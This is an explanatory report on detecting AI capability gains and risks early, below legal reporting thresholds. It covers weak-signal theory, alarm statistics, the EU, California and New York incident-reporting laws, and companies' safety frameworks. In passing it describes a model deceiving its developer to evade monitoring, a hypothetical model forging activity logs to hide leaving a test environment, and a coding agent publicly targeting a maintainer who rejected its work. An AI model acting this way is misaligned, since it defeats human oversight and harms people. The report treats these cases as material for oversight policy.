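# Detecting early signs of AI capability gains and risk below reporting thresholds

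## What a weak signal is and how a warning is judged

Laws and company policies on artificial intelligence mostly impose duties after a system has harmed someone or a test has shown that it can do something dangerous. Early warning is the attempt to learn of such developments sooner, from smaller and less certain evidence. That evidence may concern capability (what AI systems can do) or risk (what they do in use). Early warning draws on business strategy, where the idea of a weak signal arose in the 1970s, and on the statistics of detection.

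Suppose a city uses AI software to rank emergency calls by urgency. The software marks a man's heart attack as minor, the ambulance arrives an hour late, and he spends three weeks in hospital with lasting heart damage. Under the European Union's AI Act, this would be a "serious incident", and the software's provider would have to report it. The Act's definition, which the European Commission (2025) repeats in its draft guidelines on incident reporting, includes death and serious harm to a person's health. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that the draft counts even temporary impairment of the body as serious, along with any condition that puts someone in hospital or prolongs their stay.

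A week before the serious event, the same software had made the same mistake about another caller, for the same reason. A dispatcher read the transcript and overrode the ranking, and the ambulance left on time. Because no one was harmed, no one had a duty to report the mistake. A sub-threshold event is one like this, whose harm is too small or too uncertain to trigger a duty to report.

### Ansoff's weak signals

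In *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals*, Ansoff (1975) examined why the Arab oil embargo had caught so many large companies unprepared. Most of them had modern forecasting and planning systems, the lack of which was the usual explanation for the surprises that had hit firms one by one since the early 1950s. They were therefore missing something that forecasting from well-formed data did not provide.

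Ansoff graded signals by how much the observer knows, using five levels that Mankelwicz and Kitahara set out in *Numbers, quantification, and the amplification of weak strategic signals*. At the first level, managers sense only that some threat or opportunity exists. At the second, they know where it comes from. At the third, they know, at least roughly, the nature, size and timing of its effects. The fourth adds some knowledge of the possible responses, and the fifth adds a reasonable projection of the outcome. A weak signal is one at level one or two. In the dispatch centre, staff at level one might feel that the software has been behaving oddly lately, and at level two they might discover that it has trouble with callers who say very little. Once someone can estimate how many calls go wrong each month, the signal is no longer weak.

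Mankelwicz and Kitahara read Ansoff as saying that managers' main problem is searching too little and too late, rather than missing weak signals. A weak signal is therefore a reason to start searching well before it can support a conclusion.

Holopainen and Toivonen (2012), in *Weak signals*, observe that the term originally lacked an accurate definition. Van Veen and Ortt (2021), in *Unifying weak signals definitions to improve construct understanding*, found 68 papers that each described it, with no single description used more than five times. They used a cluster analysis of the keywords to build their own definition, in which a signal is weak when it lies far from the perceiver's frame of reference. Their example is Steve Ballmer of Microsoft, who saw the launch of the iPhone and dismissed the phone as too expensive and inconvenient. He did not know about the subscription model that would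 put it within most buyers' reach. If van Veen and Ortt are right, the same test result can be a strong signal to the engineer who ran the test and a weak one to a regulator who reads about it later.

Some definitions count an observation as a weak signal only if the change it points to follows. Ilmola and Kuusi (2006), in *Filters of weak signals hinder foresight*, adopt the futurist Michel Godet's definition of a weak signal as a barely perceptible factor of change that will become a strong trend. This is hard to use for anyone who has to act on signals, because only hindsight can separate weak signals from false alarms. A more usable definition is an early, ambiguous observation that may indicate a coming change but does not establish it. Under this definition, most weak signals may well come to nothing.

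Ilmola and Kuusi also describe three filters that Ansoff thought a signal must pass before an organisation acts on it. The surveillance filter is the set of methods the organisation uses to collect information. The mentality filter is the set of beliefs people use to judge that information. The power filter operates when managers ignore or delay news that would reduce their importance if true. In an AI company, a signal could be lost at the first filter because nobody runs the relevant test, at the second because somebody runs it but dismisses the odd result as a fluke, or at the third because the result reaches a manager whose product launch it would postpone. An organisation can widen its filters, but Ilmola and Kuusi point out that this also lets in irrelevant signals.

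### Leading indicators, near misses and exposure

A leading indicator is a measurement with a record of usually changing before the outcome of interest does. If the dispatch centre has counted overrides for five years, and the count has usually risen a month or two before injuries did, the count is a leading indicator. A weak signal needs no such record. It may be a single observation of a kind nobody has seen before, such as an AI system that completes a task once in 200 attempts when every earlier system failed every time.

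A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, like the call that the dispatcher caught. Unlike a weak signal, it may be unambiguous. The centre may know exactly what went wrong, why, and what would have happened otherwise. A near miss becomes a weak signal when it is unclear whether it was a one-off or the start of a pattern. Near misses can also reach the authorities late, as part of a report on a later serious incident. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists near-miss data among the contents of reports on the largest general-purpose models, but as part of the patterns that can reasonably be connected to a serious incident.

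Counts of any of these things mean little without exposure, which is how much a system is used and therefore how many opportunities there are for harm. If a centre's calls rise from 40,000 to 80,000 and its overrides rise from 12 to 24, the override rate hasn't changed, but a centre that tracked only the count would wrongly conclude that its problem had doubled.

### Three meanings of "threshold"

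A reporting threshold is the level of harm or type of event at which a law or policy requires someone to report. The dispatch software's mistake crossed one when it damaged a man's heart.

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's own framework calls for stronger safeguards, such as the ability to give real help to someone making a biological weapon. A system can cross a threshold without anything having gone wrong and without having left the laboratory. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes tests against such thresholds as tripwires rather than forecasts, because they fix what will happen if a system reaches the level but do not predict when it will. It also warns that developers' published thresholds differ substantially and that there is no reliable way to confirm whether a system has crossed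 one. Disagreement about whether a system has crossed a threshold can delay the response that the threshold was meant to make automatic.

Statisticians use "threshold" to mean the value of a measurement at which an alarm sounds. If overrides usually run at about 20 a week, the centre might decide to investigate at 35. The alert thresholds that developers set below their capability thresholds are of this kind. Whoever chooses the number can lower it to catch more real changes, but will also get more false alarms.

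Crossing one of these thresholds implies little about whether a system has crossed the others. A mediocre system can cause a death that its provider must report, and a system far above a capability threshold may have caused no reportable incident. A statistical alarm may go off when a system has neither crossed a capability threshold nor caused a reportable incident. Describing an AI system as "below the threshold" is therefore ambiguous unless the speaker names the threshold.

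### How to judge a warning

Anyone who relies on a warning method wants to know its sensitivity and its false-alarm rate. Sensitivity is the share of true changes that the method flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of cases without a change that it flags. Lowering the alarm threshold raises both rates. An alarm that sounds at 25 overrides a week will catch more real faults than one that sounds at 35, but it will also sound in more ordinary weeks.

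A correct warning is useful only if its lead time, the time between the warning and the event it warns of, is long enough to respond. If a new safeguard takes three months to build, a warning that comes a week ahead leaves the developer with little to do except stop using the system. This creates pressure to act sooner, on weaker evidence, as Ansoff expected in complex environments. A long lead time does not help much if the warning is about the wrong thing. Mengesha and colleagues note that an influenza pandemic topped the United Kingdom's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations still failed to anticipate the spread of COVID-19 by people without symptoms.

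The quantity that matters most to the person who receives an alarm is different again: given that the alarm has sounded, how likely is it to be right? Take a detector that catches 90% of true changes and wrongly flags 5% of everything else. It sounds like a good instrument. Now use it where only 1% of cases involve a true change. In 10,000 cases the results would on average be these:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
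|---|---|---|---|
| True change | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No change | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Of the 585 alarms, 90 are right, or about 15%. The share is this low because true changes are so rare that a small error rate among the 9,900 uneventful cases produces far more alarms than a high success rate among the 100 real ones. The result depends heavily on the 1% base rate. If the base rate were 10%, two out of three alarms from the same detector would be right. At the 1% base rate, catching every true change would raise the share of correct alarms only to 17%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 48%.

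Whether a 15% chance that an alarm is right justifies a response depends on the loss from each kind of error. Let *F* be the loss from responding to a false alarm and *M* the extra loss from failing to respond to a true one. Responding reduces the expected loss when the probability that the alarm is right exceeds *F* / (*F* + *M*). If *M* is 20 times *F*, this threshold is 1/21, or just under 5%, so a 15% chance is easily enough. If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 50%. The choice of response therefore matters as much as the detector. An afternoon of extra testing has a low *F*, so a weak signal can justify it, while withdrawing a product that millions of people use has a high *F* and requires better evidence.

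### Adding a second signal

Extra testing is valuable because a second signal can change the odds greatly. In the example, the odds of a true change are 1 to 99 before any alarm. The detector is 18 times as likely to sound when there is a true change as when there isn't (90% divided by 5%), so an alarm multiplies the odds by 18. They become 18 to 99, which is the same 15% probability as before. If a second, independent detector of equal quality also sounds, the odds are multiplied by 18 again and become 324 to 99, a probability of about 77%.

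But requiring both detectors to raise an alarm will catch only 81% of true changes (90% of 90%), and may delay the warning. One answer is to start a search at the first alarm and save the expensive response for the second.

Two detectors are independent if a false alarm from the first doesn't make a false alarm from the second more likely when nothing is changing, and a correct alarm from the first doesn't make a correct alarm from the second more likely when a change is real. If both rely on the same flawed test, so that the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms, the probability of a real change after two alarms is only about 25%. If the second merely copies the first, the probability stays at 15%, however many copies there are.

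Repeated reports of one event are easy to mistake for independent evidence. Kuusi and Hiltunen (2007), in *The Signification Process of the Future Sign*, distinguish the primary signs that an event gives off from the secondary signs that observers produce when they pass the news on. In their example, a meteor approaching the earth first appears as a small spot of light. The light's growth as the meteor comes nearer is new evidence, but newspaper articles about the spot multiply whether or not anyone has looked at the sky again. Similarly, twenty posts about one screenshot of a chatbot's misbehaviour count as one observation. High scores on two tests also count as roughly one observation if the tests share questions that the AI system saw in training. A user's complaint and a fault in the system's logs are closer to two observations, provided that the complaint did not lead someone to find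 the fault.

### Why AI is a hard case

The arithmetic above assumed known inputs, but for AI nobody knows them with any confidence. Systems change quickly, so error rates measured on last year's models may not hold for this year's, and a comfortable lead time can shrink before anyone notices. Mengesha and colleagues add that capabilities can emerge abruptly and that experts' estimates of when advanced AI will arrive differ by orders of magnitude. Private companies hold much of the relevant data, including usage records and internal test results, so outsiders cannot easily check whether two reported signals come from one source.

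Past disasters are also few, and sensitivity can be measured only on cases where the bad event happened. If a method gave warning of three disasters out of three, its true sensitivity could still be as low as 37% at the usual 95% confidence. It would take 29 successes in a row to show that the method catches at least 90% of disasters. Official planning faces the same shortage of past cases. The United Kingdom's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or judged less likely than once in 100,000 years. Mengesha and colleagues argue that advanced AI poses the kind of novel, highly uncertain risk that such rules exclude.

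False-alarm rates are easier to learn because uneventful weeks are plentiful and each one is a test. Near misses can partly make up for the shortage of disasters, since they are usually more common. But they can stand in for disasters only to the extent that the two have the same causes. They did in the dispatch centre, but a new field would need its own evidence of this.

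## What incident reporting laws require and what falls below their thresholds

The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all require AI companies to report certain harmful events to a public authority. Nearly all of their triggers apply only after harm has happened. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that such rules will keep missing certain kinds of harm. How far that is true depends on details that short summaries tend to obscure. In California, for instance, a single injury can be enough to require a report, though summaries can give the impression that only disasters with more than 50 victims count.

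| Law | Who must report | Usual deadline | Shorter deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days after becoming aware of the incident | 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority, or the EU's AI Office for some systems |
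| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | – | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
| SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days after discovering the incident | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | California's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, the police or another suitable authority |
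| RAISE Act | Frontier developers | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that an incident has occurred | 24 hours, as in California | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour notice, as in California |

### The European Union

According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the AI Act defines a serious incident as any incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes: death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Only the fundamental-rights outcome requires no physical or material damage, so a hiring system that unlawfully rejects older applicants might qualify.

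Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 73* page, a provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. After a death, suspicion of a link is enough. The provider may also send an incomplete report and finish it later. A provider must therefore sometimes report before it is sure that its system caused the harm, but generally not before it is sure that harm occurred.

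The basic duty in Article 73 covers serious incidents only. The two-day deadline covers a "widespread infringement", which includes unlawful acts *likely* to harm the collective interests of people in several member states, but this wording probably shortens a deadline and does not create a separate duty to report.

Some incidents are reported under laws other than the AI Act. If the AI system is a medical device or a safety component of one, the AI Act requires a report only for breaches of fundamental rights. The same applies to certain providers that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws. An authority looking for a common fault across hospitals, banks and employers may therefore have to combine reports from more than one reporting system.

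It is not entirely clear when providers will have to start reporting incidents under Article 73. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists 2 December 2027 as the start date for rules on high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for rules on AI built into regulated products. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the Annex III group as stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. The group includes software that ranks emergency calls. Yet Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* lists the duty to report serious incidents as in force since 2 August 2026. Both can be right if Article 73 already applies but the rules that make a system "high-risk" do not. In that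 case few providers, if any, will have anything to report under Article 73 before December 2027.

The makers of the largest general-purpose models, such as those behind popular chatbots, have had a separate duty since August 2025. Article 55, which act legal quotes, requires them to track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice turns the Act's provisions on systemic risk into more specific commitments, including incident reporting, for the companies that sign it. The European Commission's AI Office receives the reports. It will also receive some reports under Article 73, because the Omnibus gave it a larger enforcement role. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes that role as covering systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model.

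The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning as the first purpose of the reporting duty, so that authorities can spot harmful patterns at an early stage. The duty serves this purpose only in a narrow sense, because it does not require anyone to report near misses. A report of one patient's heart damage may help authorities recognize the risk to the next patient, but a near miss the week before could go unreported.

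### California and New York

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident", which the California State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines as any of these:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's behaviour), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
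2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Catastrophic risk is defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition excludes risks from information that is already publicly available in similar form.

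These figures do not apply to stolen weights or loss of control. A developer that loses control of a model has to report it if one person breaks an arm as a result. But if thieves copy a model's weights and nobody is known to have been injured, the theft does not meet the definition.

Deception is the only trigger that requires no harm, and the only one with an exception for evaluations. The exception covers tests "designed to elicit this behavior", so if engineers set up a scenario to find out whether a model will switch off its own monitoring, and it does, they have nothing to report. But if they are testing the model's hacking skills and it forges its activity logs to hide that it has left the test environment, the exception does not seem to apply, because the test had a different purpose. The developer would still have to decide whether the forgery demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic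 risk, which means applying the 50-victim standard to harm that might happen. A developer that would prefer not to report could find some room for argument in that judgment.

Under the Act, large frontier developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for failing to report. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but do not face this penalty.

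New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025, on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it to resemble California's law. The rewrite became law on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026). The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now repeats California's four triggers almost word for word and will apply from 1 January 2027.

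New York differs mainly in how soon a developer must report and how certain it must be. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that the governor had wanted California's 15 days and a duty that began only once an incident had definitely taken place. Legislators obtained a 72-hour deadline, which starts when the developer either determines that an incident occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one did. The developer can therefore be less certain before it has to report, but the incident must be just as severe. For example, a developer that is certain its model was stolen has to report only if it also reasonably believes that the stolen model has injured someone.

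### Channels below the thresholds

Other parts of these laws can give authorities information before any reporting trigger applies. Every three months, a large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models. New York will require the same. Signs of trouble may appear first during internal use, since a company can use a model before the public has access.

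But a developer that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise. Whether it must make one depends largely on the published safety framework that it writes and must follow. The framework has to address risks from internal use, including models that circumvent oversight. The developer may also choose a different reasonable schedule for the summaries, though in New York the office has to agree. The summaries concern catastrophic risk, so a dozen small failures of an internal coding agent will appear in one only if somebody at the company connects them with a possible catastrophe.

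When large developers release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security.

Employees can also report risks before any incident has occurred. California protects staff responsible for managing these risks when they report to the state's Attorney General or a federal authority. They must have reasonable cause to believe that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and normally share its contents with officers and directors every quarter. This could help a signal get past what Ansoff called the power filter, because employees don't have to rely on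 a manager who wants to protect a launch to pass it on.

Members of the public can also submit reports. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a confidential portal for both the public and developers. The state must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public.

### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Gomez and colleagues tested whether criteria for escalating AI incidents catch the cases they are meant to. They built a framework of eight criteria from AI regulation and from rules in public health, finance and other fields. They then applied it to ten incidents to see whether it would have flagged each one, at which step, and on what evidence.

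An assessor using the framework first checks whether AI was a cause of the incident and whether the incident belongs to an excluded field, such as military use. If the incident involves help with a mass-casualty weapon, theft of model weights or loss of control, the assessor escalates it immediately, even if no harm has followed. In other cases, the assessor looks for earlier incidents with the same root cause and judges them together. The assessor then considers the type and severity of the harm, its spread across borders, any irreversible damage that affects other countries, and near misses that reveal a failure other systems may share. Each case is finally classified as "escalate" (countries need to coordinate), "alert" (they should share information or offer support) or "discard" (no international response is necessary).

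Five of the ten incidents were classified as "escalate". One was a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code. The others were a wave of sexualised deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok, psychological harm among chatbot users, and two influence operations linked to Russian military intelligence. Two others were classified as alerts. In one, security researchers took less than three minutes to get into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and obtained about 1.5 million access tokens. In the other, an AI coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution.

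The three discarded cases were the use of AI for military targeting, an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, and a school shooting. The ricin case came close to the kind of event that early warning is for. The police had stopped the alleged plot, but nobody had confirmed that AI played a part, and the accused already knew some toxicology. The framework has an immediate trigger for help with such weapons, but the test for whether AI was a cause comes first. A case in which AI's role is unknown can therefore be discarded before anyone considers how bad the outcome might have been. Nothing in the ricin case shows whether a chatbot helped, so it is unclear whether the framework was right to discard it or missed a serious near miss.

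Before the school shooting, OpenAI's internal systems flagged violent conversations with the future attacker, and the company allegedly did not tell the authorities. Gomez and colleagues excluded this case because the AI had not caused the attack. The flagged conversations were a possible warning, which has no obvious place in a framework that begins with causation.

The ten cases provide limited evidence that the framework works. The team chose them to cover several areas of risk, and all were already known, so the sample cannot include harms that nobody noticed. It also contains no ordinary weeks or harmless malfunctions, so it cannot be used to estimate a false-alarm rate. A framework that escalated everything would have done well on most of these cases. The people who built the framework also judged whether its classifications were right, and they acknowledge that other assessors might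 decide differently.

Two of the five escalations, the deepfakes and the psychological harm, seem open to question. Gomez and colleagues report that both passed the severity test, which requires level 4 on a five-level scale, once the assessors grouped the individual events. They also report that, under the scale's quantified descriptions, neither case reached level 4 in any single category of harm. Both scored 3 in several categories, and the scale had no rule for combining these scores. These two escalations seem to have depended on the assessors' sense that the harm was severe.

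The exercise also did not directly test the paper's claims about the law. The team ran the incidents through its own framework, but not through Article 73 or SB 53. The claim that existing laws under-detect harm rests mainly on a reading of those laws, which anyone can check against the texts.

### Four causes of under-detection

The first cause Gomez and colleagues identify is that the duty to report begins only once harm is confirmed. A developer may see that a model has given someone useful advice on a weapon, or that its weights have leaked, but cannot see what happens next. A hospital that later treats the victims sees the harm but knows nothing about the model. A duty that depends on both facts may never arise, because no single organisation knows both.

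Their quotation from SB 53 understates the problem because it comes from the Act's chapter on whistleblowers, whose definition also covers a theft of model weights that causes property damage. The definition that governs a developer's duty to report covers such a theft only if it causes death or bodily injury.

One proposal would allow escalation before harm under three conditions: the time to intervene is short, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no one can see both the danger and its consequences. Similarly, countries must notify the World Health Organization of any case of smallpox. The comparison is imperfect because a laboratory can confirm smallpox, whereas experts may disagree about whether a chatbot's answer gave real help to someone building a weapon.

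Laws also apply their thresholds to each incident separately. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk refers to harm "arising from a single incident", so fifty incidents with one victim each do not meet it, even if they have the same cause. If ten cities used the same dispatch software and each had three near misses in a month involving callers who say very little, thirty near misses with one cause would be good evidence of a dangerous fault, but no city would have a duty to report its three. EU rules for the financial sector, by contrast, require firms to combine computer incidents that share a root cause. The AI Act mentions risks that spread at scale but has no procedure for grouping small events.

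A third weakness is that a company may be unable to tell whether an incident meets a definition. To know whether its system has breached "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights", a provider has to list the relevant obligations, work out what would breach each one, and find something in its own data that would reveal a breach. The Commission's draft guidance helps with some of the other outcomes. For environmental damage, it points to the earlier condition of the site and to the duration, extent and reversibility of the damage, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*. For harm to health, it uses a hospital stay as a test, which is easy to apply, but the hospital is more likely than the software company to know about the stay.

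Gomez and colleagues argue that California's thresholds of 50 victims and $1 billion are clear but so high that moderately severe events fall below them, such as a cyber breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users. They treat these figures as governing the whole Act, but the Act sets a lower bar for stolen weights and loss of control. Their example still seems to fall outside the reporting duty, because psychological harm is not obviously "bodily injury".

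The fourth cause is the standing condition, a continuing, low-level harm across many people with no single event to report. For example, developers' own figures suggest that chatbots may make a small share of their users more delusional, a harm that would have no clear start or end. Under a rule written for events, such a condition counts either as an incident that never stops or as no incident at all. In the first case, the alarm is always on and people learn to ignore it. In the second, a harm that affects hundreds of thousands of people is never reported to the authorities. Gomez and colleagues admit that their own framework has the same difficulty.

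### Monitoring against a tolerance

For standing conditions, they propose a different trigger, an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of a harm. Banks already handle fraud this way, expecting some losses every month and escalating when losses exceed a set tolerance.

Suppose a chatbot company checks a random sample of 100,000 conversations a month and usually finds about 50 in which the chatbot encourages a delusion. It sets its tolerance at 75. If the true rate stays the same and the conversations are independent, the count will reach 75 by chance in fewer than one month in a thousand. If the true rate doubles, the count will almost certainly exceed 75 in the first month.

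A rise of one fifth, from 50 to an average of 60, is much harder to catch because the count will reach 75 in only about one month in 30. Yet on a service with a billion conversations a month, the same rise would mean 100,000 more harmful conversations every month. Counting over a longer period solves much of this problem. Over a year, the expected total rises from 600 to 720, an increase that would almost never happen by chance. The proposal therefore includes sustained increases over a set period among its possible triggers, along with sudden spikes and fixed limits for particular harms.

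For such a system to work, developers and regulators would first have to agree on categories of harm, because figures from companies that measure different things cannot be combined or compared. The companies would then need to measure continuously, whereas so far they have published one-off snapshots. Both steps would have to come before anyone set a tolerance. Gomez and colleagues warn that if the tolerance is set first, each developer will in effect choose its own baseline.

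Another drawback of a baseline is that it treats the existing level of harm as normal. If 50 conversations in 100,000 was already too many, an alarm that responds only to change will not go off. A baseline that the company updates every month could also rise along with the harm. A fixed limit avoids both problems, but somebody has to decide how much harm is acceptable, which can't be worked out from the statistics.

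### The case for high thresholds

One advantage of high thresholds is a lighter burden on companies. California's legislators wrote that they wanted to learn of serious risks from the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. They were explaining which companies the Act covers, but the same reasoning applies to the number of reports each company must file, because engineers who have to document every odd output within 72 hours have less time to fix the faults.

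A low threshold can also overload the authority that receives the reports. Suppose it receives 20 reports a year under a high threshold and 4,000 under a low one. If 1% of the 4,000 point to something serious, staff have to find those 40 among 3,960 others. At two hours per report, a first reading would take 8,000 hours, or about five people working for a year. A well-funded office could manage that, but following up the reports properly would take far more work, and staff who have opened ninety harmless reports in a row may not read the next one carefully.

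A lower reporting threshold would also put more sensitive information into government files. A detailed account of how a model almost helped someone make a weapon, for example, could be dangerous in the wrong hands. The California State Legislature exempted incident reports, internal-use assessments and employee reports from public records requests, finding that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This risk is a stronger argument against publishing reports than against collecting them. The same law allows the state to receive them in confidence, restricts access to the internal-use summaries to staff who need them, and provides for an annual public report with anonymised totals from 2027.

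A lower threshold need not mean more urgent reports, which is the best reply to concerns about burden and overload. The evidence required for any warning can depend on how burdensome the response is. A company could keep the 72-hour report for injuries and the most dangerous events, and add a quarterly table of near misses by cause and amount of use. The table would take little effort to read, and the authority could ask for details where a number looked odd. Gomez and colleagues' distinction between "alert" and "escalate" follows a similar logic.

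They also argue that reporting should be mandatory, because developers are usually the only ones who can see a hazard before it causes harm and have the least incentive to reveal it. This argument is persuasive for hazards inside a company's own systems but less so for influence campaigns. Intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors uncovered the Russian operations, and Gomez and colleagues conclude that even perfect sharing of data among AI developers would not have revealed the pattern.

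Nobody has measured how many useful warnings a lower threshold would add or how many false alarms would come with them. New York could find out without passing another law, because the RAISE Act allows its new office to consider additional reporting requirements that serve safety and transparency. These might include a trial of quarterly near-miss counts.

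## Capability tests that raise an alarm before the critical level

Tests can reveal a dangerous ability before anyone has used it, unlike incident reports, so AI companies rely on them in their safety frameworks. In the full version of this design, a company defines a capability threshold and sets a lower alert threshold, usually on a test that is easier and cheaper than any that would prove the dangerous ability itself. It then repeats the test often enough that a model can't go from below the alert threshold to above the capability threshold between tests.

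Suppose a company wants much stronger safeguards for any model able to complete hacking projects that would take a skilled person 40 hours. It might set its alarm at 14-hour projects and test every six months. Whether 14 hours is low enough depends on how fast models improve.

### The current frameworks

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) follows this design most closely. Google calls its capability thresholds "critical capability levels" and uses "early warning evaluations" to measure how far a model is from each one. It also defines alert thresholds, which may draw on expert judgment as well as scores, to flag that a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. When a model sets off an alert, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which usually includes stronger security and safeguards against misuse.

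If the assessors decide that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. This is sensible if the original threshold was a bad guess, but it also allows a company to dismiss an alert by changing the threshold. The framework gives no figures for the alert thresholds, so readers could not tell whether a company had corrected a bad guess or dismissed a valid alert.

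Google has no fixed testing interval. It fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it, and repeats the assessment for a later version of the model if new abilities could undermine the original case for accepting the risk. It may test more often if progress is fast. When Google DeepMind (2024), the company's AI laboratory, announced the first version of its safety framework, it promised to test often enough to have warning before a model reached a critical level. If a model reached the alert level before the safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind planned to pause deployment or development, or to add protocols such as more precise tests. The current version of the framework leaves the choice of measures to the response plan.

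In April 2026 Google added a lower set of "tracked capability levels" for significant but less than severe harm. One level covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Another covers models that understand their own situation and can get around basic oversight. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new levels but notes that the framework still relies on internal judgment with little external accountability.

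OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds in each field. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and Critical if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified those safeguards.

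The High level therefore serves partly as an early warning of Critical. OpenAI makes this explicit for AI self-improvement, where it wants its investments in security to be well advanced by the time a model reaches High. A model can reach Critical in this field by meeting either what OpenAI calls a leading indicator or a lagging one. The leading indicator is an AI agent that does research at a superhuman level. The lagging indicator is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. If a generation takes four weeks and confirmation takes three months, three generations would pass before the lagging criterion applied.

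OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). In late October, *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (Help Net Security, 2026) still used the April 2025 version's definition of Critical.

Anthropic has moved furthest from the original design. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company once committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still has capability thresholds, such as the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make chemical or biological weapons. It has no alert thresholds, and Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a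 threshold.

Anthropic instead publishes a risk report every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It also does so within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. A written argument can include evidence that no single score captures, but outsiders can't know in advance which result would count as an alarm.

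*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. A company that copied the industry's best practices would have scored only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation. The scores predate the current Google and Anthropic frameworks, and they measure written commitments, which may differ from what companies do. Stelling and colleagues argue that thresholds should include a safety margin because dangerous abilities could arise unexpectedly. Neither Google nor Anthropic currently specifies how large that margin should be.

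### How far below the threshold the alarm must sit

The margin between the alert threshold and the critical level can be estimated from the speed of progress. A convenient measure is a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. If time horizons double every four months, they grow by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, in six months. A model that scores just under the alert threshold in January could therefore have a time horizon 2.8 times as long in July. For the July test to take place no later than the model reaches the critical level, the alert threshold must be at most 1/2.8 of that level, or about 35%. In the hacking example, where the critical level is 40 hours, the alert threshold would be at most 14 hours.

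In the worst case this leaves no lead time at all, because the model reaches the critical level on the day of the July test. A company that needs *L* months to build its safeguards has to add them to the testing interval *T*. If *D* is the doubling time, the highest safe alert threshold, as a share of the critical level, is 1 / 2^((*T* + *L*)/*D*):

| Doubling time | Test every 3 months | Test every 6 months | Test every 6 months, with 3 months to respond |
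|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 74% | 55% | 41% |
| 4 months | 59% | 35% | 21% |
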